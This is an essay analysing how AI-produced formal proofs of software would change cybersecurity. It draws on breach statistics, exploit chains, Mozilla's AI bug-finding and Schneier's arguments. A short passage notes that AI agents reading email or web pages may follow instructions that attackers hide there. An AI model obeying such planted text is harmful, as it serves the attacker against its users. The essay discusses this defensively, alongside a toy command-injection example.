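Proof size is a practical limit on checking. con-leche checks Lean's mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. At that rate, a billion lines would take 11 hours. The crash proofs alone came to 180 million lines. De Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside checkers does not scale to the largest projects, some of which may exceed a billion lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on rechecking only what has changed. These are ordinary engineering problems that AI should help with.

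### Shared assumptions and physical ones

Leip points out that the checker and the machine model are one-time costs, whereas each program needs its own specification. If experts spent $10 million examining a model of x86 and Linux, and a million proofs relied on it, the examination would cost $10 per proof. The same is true of a verified compiler or operating-system kernel. A model needs updating for new processors and Linux versions, but it doesn't need rebuilding for each program. The unproved code around each program is a recurring cost unless AI proves that too.

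Sharing also concentrates the risk, because if the model describes one instruction incorrectly, every program that uses that instruction could have a misleading proof. An attacker who finds the error could search all those programs for ones to exploit. But errors in the shared parts should be easier to find, since so many users have a reason to check them. After a correction, agents could redo the affected proofs automatically. Keles thinks the trusted base is still huge even for proofs about machine code, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without listing what was proved and what was trusted. With shared models and checkers, most of that list could be the same for every program.

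A proof cannot establish its physical assumptions, such as that a particular chip has no manufacturing defect, that its memory will hold its contents, or that nobody replaced it during delivery. Nor can a proof establish that its model includes every way a secret could leak. Before 2018, most models omitted the instructions a processor executes and then discards, and checking the proofs more carefully could not have revealed the omission.

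A superintelligent AI could make these assumptions much safer without proving them. It could test chips far more thoroughly, look for new kinds of leak before attackers do, and design simpler processors with fewer hidden mechanisms. It could also run each calculation on three chips and take the majority answer, so that two would have to fail together to produce a wrong one. If each chip fails independently once in a million calculations, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. A design flaw that all three share would remove the benefit, so the chips should come from different designers.

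These assumptions matter more the closer an attacker can get to the hardware. A stranger on the internet cannot easily measure the power use of a server in a locked building, but someone holding a bank card can measure the card's power use, heat the card, or briefly cut its voltage so that it skips the instruction that checks the PIN.

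## What attackers could still do if most code were proved

Few attackers get close enough to a chip to measure its power use. Most attack over the internet, and many get in without exploiting a software flaw. How much proving most code would help therefore depends on how attackers get in today and what they would switch to.

### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 data breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. The telecoms company collects the records from almost a hundred organizations, such as police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives similar figures for the break-ins that Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigated in 2025.

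| How the attack began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Deceiving people | 22% | 17% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Mistakes, such as misconfiguration | 8% | not listed |
| Insiders | 3% | 6% |
| Suppliers | 48%, overlapping with other rows | 5% |
| An earlier break-in by another group | not listed | 10% |
| Compromised websites and malicious adverts | not listed | 8% |

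Verizon's 31% leaves out breaches that began with a mistake or an insider's misuse of access. Including those, software flaws started about 28% of breaches. The two supplier figures differ so much because Verizon's category is broader. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) explains that it includes flaws in products the victim bought from a vendor.

The table mostly shows how breaches began, but attackers often use several methods in one attack. Credential abuse started 13% of the breaches but was involved in 39%, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

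Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* notes that software flaws started only 20% of breaches in the previous year's data. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the increase to slow patching and points out that the data predate the surge in AI bug-finding. Organizations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. Many victims could therefore have stopped the attack by installing an update that already existed.

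### What each level of proof would remove

In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory-safety bugs made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. A year later, Google's Chrome team reported about the same share for the browser's serious security bugs. This often-quoted figure comes from counting flaws in large C and C++ codebases. It does not describe all software or measure how often attackers use these bugs.

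Memory-safety bugs are a minority of the flaws that attackers use. In 2025 Google tracked 90 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and about 35% were memory-safety bugs (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). If the same share applied to the 28% of breaches that began with a software flaw, proofs of memory safety would have blocked the first step in about 10% of all breaches. This estimate is rough because it treats every flaw as equally common in attacks.

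For ordinary companies, the true share may be lower. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and none was a memory-safety bug. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the types of flaw behind 182 exploited vulnerabilities. Three of the top ten are memory-safety flaws, but command injection ranks first.

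Suppose a website shrinks photos by running the command `shrink` followed by a file name chosen by the visitor. A visitor who names a file `x.jpg; send-passwords` can make the server run a second command. The program never touches the wrong memory, so a proof of memory safety would not rule out this attack. A proof of functional correctness would rule it out if the specification required the server to run only `shrink`, on exactly one file, whatever the file's name.

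Proved access control would have stopped the SAP attack. The flaw let strangers upload files to a server without permission, and attackers could combine it with another flaw to run their own code. The server lacked a short rule that nobody can upload a file without passing a permission check. SAP could prove once, for all its customers, that its software enforces that rule.

If every program had proofs of memory safety, functional correctness and access control, and the specifications were good, attackers could no longer take the first step in about 28% of breaches. The proofs would also prevent some of the earlier break-ins that other groups now exploit. Proof could prevent some mistakes too. For example, an AI could check a company's settings to make sure strangers can't read its customer records, but it couldn't stop a clerk from mailing a letter to the wrong address.

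Stolen credentials and deception would mostly still work. In one campaign that Mandiant describes, attackers phoned employees and persuaded them to approve an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate app. The software then followed its access rules and gave the app the company's data. Access control that has been proved correct can limit the damage, because a thief with a sales clerk's password gets only what the clerk is allowed to see.

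### Why attacks need several flaws

These shares could understate the value of proof, because some attacks need several flaws in a row. A malicious web page that exploits a bug in Firefox usually gains control of only one confined process. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that real attackers generally need further flaws to escape that process and get past the operating system's defences.

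Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has ten flaws, seven of which are memory-safety bugs. An attacker could combine these flaws into 1,000 possible chains. Proofs of memory safety would leave three flaws in each layer, and so 27 chains. Removing 70% of the flaws would break 97% of the chains, but an attacker needs only one that works.

Blocking a single route of attack can therefore have a large effect. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering the shared templates from which the browser's privileged code builds objects. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later had AI models attack Firefox, they found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs, and the change had blocked them.

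This argument is strongest for browsers and phones, which have many layers of defence. It is weaker for business servers, where one command-injection flaw can give an attacker control immediately.

### Where attackers would go next

Attackers already switch targets when defences improve. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count, a historic low. Attackers who escaped a browser's sandbox that year did so through the operating system or the software for particular graphics chips, rather than through general flaws in the sandbox. Charrier and colleagues caution that attackers have also become better at hiding, so the count may miss some browser attacks.

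Attacks on people have changed similarly. Email phishing started 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher (2026) attributes the fall to better automated filters and says attackers turned to the telephone instead. Voice phishing started 11% of the 2025 cases. Some callers pretended to be employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change login protections.

If proof stopped every attack that begins with a software flaw, but half of those attackers found another way in, breaches would fall by about 14%, and they would not fall if all of those attackers did.

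With today's methods, attackers seem unlikely to shift completely from exploiting software to deceiving people, because one flaw in a popular server program can be used against thousands of companies, while a phone call takes someone's time for each victim. AI could remove much of that difference. A superintelligent AI could hold convincing conversations with every employee of a company at once, in the voices of people they know.

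Software can stop some attacks that rely on deceiving people. A security key, for example, will not log its owner in to a fake website, even if the owner believes the site is real. An attacker would then have to persuade the help desk to register a new key. The company could require two employees to approve each new key and prove that its software enforces the rule, but the attacker could try to deceive both employees.

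Attackers could also recruit insiders or become insiders themselves. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers whom the victims had hired. Some criminals bribed employees for their credentials.

Companies are also letting AI agents read messages and take actions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and the agent may follow them. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will ignore every such instruction. Engineers could still prove that an agent that reads strangers' emails cannot send money, even if it follows an attacker's instructions.

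### When AI finds flaws faster than owners fix them

Proved programs would run beside unproved ones for years, while AI keeps getting better at finding flaws in the unproved ones. In the best-documented case so far, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and few open-source projects have that many people.

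Mozilla kept fixing vulnerabilities after April. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed another 167, of which 108 were rated high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn against using such counts to measure security, since vendors need not publish the flaws they find themselves. Mozilla has sped up its releases since September, so users get each fix sooner.

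Attackers can also use each fix to find the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can turn Firefox patches into attacks on older versions. A patch can therefore increase the danger for people who haven't installed it. But Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available.

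AI bug-finding had not caused a large increase in successful attacks by mid-2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited about 14 (1.3%). Across all vulnerabilities, VulnCheck counted roughly 200 exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in earlier years, even though the number published had grown sharply. These figures could rise, because evidence of an attack often appears much later.

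Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use its Mythos model to find flaws. According to VulnCheck, the project had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published vulnerabilities. Some of the other findings were probably duplicates, false alarms or flaws that vendors fixed quietly. The rest may still need checking and fixing, and attackers with a similar model could find them too.

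Abandoned devices would be the most vulnerable, because nobody patches them. Of the 90 zero-days Google counted in 2025, 21 were in security and networking products. Many routers and similar devices at the edge of company networks can't run the tools that detect intruders, and Kutscher describes attackers who stayed on such equipment for nearly 400 days.

Proving other programs secure would make a hijacked router less useful to an attacker. The attacker could not use it to read messages between two phones with sound encryption, for example. But they could still block the messages, or use thousands of hijacked routers to overwhelm a hospital's website.

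Even a small amount of unproved code can leave a large risk. Suppose a company has 100 programs that strangers can reach, and each unproved one has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. If the company has proofs for 95 of them, there is still a 67% chance that at least one of the other five has such a flaw. Proving four more would reduce that chance to 20%. The company could also isolate the unproved programs, so that an attacker who took one over would find nothing valuable there.

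### How proof compares with other defences

Some defenders think AI can make software secure enough without proof. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that a program's defects are "finite" and that defenders can now find them all (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). If each search finds 90% of the remaining flaws and defenders fix them, three searches would reduce 400 flaws to 40, then 4, then probably none.

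This calculation assumes that the flaws are equally easy to find. If an AI misses a flaw because the flaw is too subtle, the same AI will probably miss it next time. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives some evidence of this. A scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and then an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview found 271. Mozilla had also improved its methods between the scans, so the change of model does not explain the whole difference. Still, code in which one model finds no flaws can contain many that a better model would find.

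Bug-finding could be enough if defenders always have AI at least as good as the attackers' and use it first. Proof is more useful when defenders can't be sure of that. Galois calls a finished proof "the last patch you need", but this is true only for the flaws the theorem rules out, and only until someone changes the program.

Memory-safe languages provide a narrower guarantee without requiring a new proof for each program. They prevent memory-safety bugs but not other flaws, such as a missing permission check. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety bugs had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, mainly because its developers wrote new code in safer languages. They did not have to replace most of the old code, because its flaws became rarer as people found and fixed them. This suggests that proving new code could also bring much of the benefit early.

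Isolation limits the damage from flaws of every kind, as long as the isolating code itself has no flaws. In Firefox, the AI found a way out of the sandbox for third-party libraries through a gap in the checks on data leaving it. seL4 avoids much of this risk because its isolation has been formally proved.

| Defence | What it guarantees | How soon it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bug-finding and patching | Nothing about the flaws it misses | Within days, for users who update | People to review and release fixes |
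| Memory-safe languages | Almost no memory errors, if the compiler is right | At once for new code, over years for old code | Rewriting old code |
| Isolation | A hijacked program can reach only what its permissions allow | After engineers redesign the system | Dividing the system into parts |
| Proof | The stated property, for every input and attacker in the model | After hours to weeks of AI work per component in 2026 | Specifications, computing and upkeep |

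These defences can cover one another's gaps. Isolation may be the only affordable protection for an old program that nobody will ever prove.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier considered how AI could change the balance between attackers and defenders. The essay is mainly about finding and patching flaws, but much of it also applies to proof.

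Defenders have an advantage because fixing a flaw permanently denies it to every attacker. They can also share the work, since a fix for one library helps everyone who installs it. Proof strengthens both advantages, because one theorem can rule out thousands of flaws that nobody has found.

Attackers can reuse one flaw against many targets, whereas a fix may require several vendors and all their customers to cooperate. Schneier doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the program and more testing. Customers also delay updates for fear of breaking something, though they would have less to test if a proof showed which inputs a patch affects.

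Schneier expects new software to favour defenders. For existing software, he thinks defenders will gain the advantage if AI can speed up patching and testing. Otherwise, attackers will still have time to exploit each flaw before customers install a fix. He also imagines "instant software", which an AI writes for one person and may delete after use. Outsiders would find it harder to attack because they would rarely have a copy to study. But its owner would be unlikely to read a specification for a program they need for an afternoon. Standard proofs, such as a proof that the program cannot send files to strangers, would suit it better.

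Even in his most optimistic scenario, attackers turn to users and to loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers never intended. He thinks code free of vulnerabilities is impossible, though AI could come close. A proof can rule out vulnerabilities for a stated property in a stated machine model. The loopholes would remain, and a superintelligent attacker could search specifications for them as thoroughly as today's AI searches code.

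Proving most code would probably favour defenders overall, because it would permanently remove the attacks that are easiest to repeat against thousands of victims. The advantage would be smallest during the transition and for organizations whose main weakness is staff who can be deceived.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Intelligence agencies would lose some of their current methods. They collect software flaws that they hope "nobody but us" can find, and use them to spy on foreign governments, companies and suspected criminals. Cheap AI bug-finding already threatens these collections because vendors can now find the same flaws, and proofs would eliminate whole categories of them at once.

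The few remaining flaws would be worth far more to attackers. If a million proofs relied on the same model of the machine, a mistake in that model could be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency. Agencies could also recruit employees, tamper with hardware during delivery, or press governments to require that specifications give them access. These agencies often help protect their own country's networks, so they would also benefit from proved code.

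Companies that sell spyware have fewer alternatives than other attackers because their products depend on breaking into phones, often through chains of three or more flaws. If proof made such chains rare, these companies would have to charge much more or find other ways in. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to them and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Google has also reported that many of these customers use zero-days in attacks that erode human rights, so the victims of those attacks would be among those who would most clearly benefit from proved code.

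Small firms could gain a lot from proved code with little effort, because they rarely write their own software and could receive proved versions from vendors in ordinary updates. Verizon found that 26% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses began with a software flaw, and that 55% involved a third party.

They also can't easily tell which vendors to trust. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues in *The End of Cybersecurity* (Foreign Affairs, reposted by QOSHE) that buyers can't judge how secure a product is, so vendors compete on price and convenience and leave customers to bear the harm from insecure software. A proof would give buyers something they could check. A dentist would not read the theorem, but an insurer could, and could charge a lower premium if the software's maker has proved that strangers cannot read the patient records. A dentist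 whose software comes from a company that has closed would get neither the proof nor the discount.
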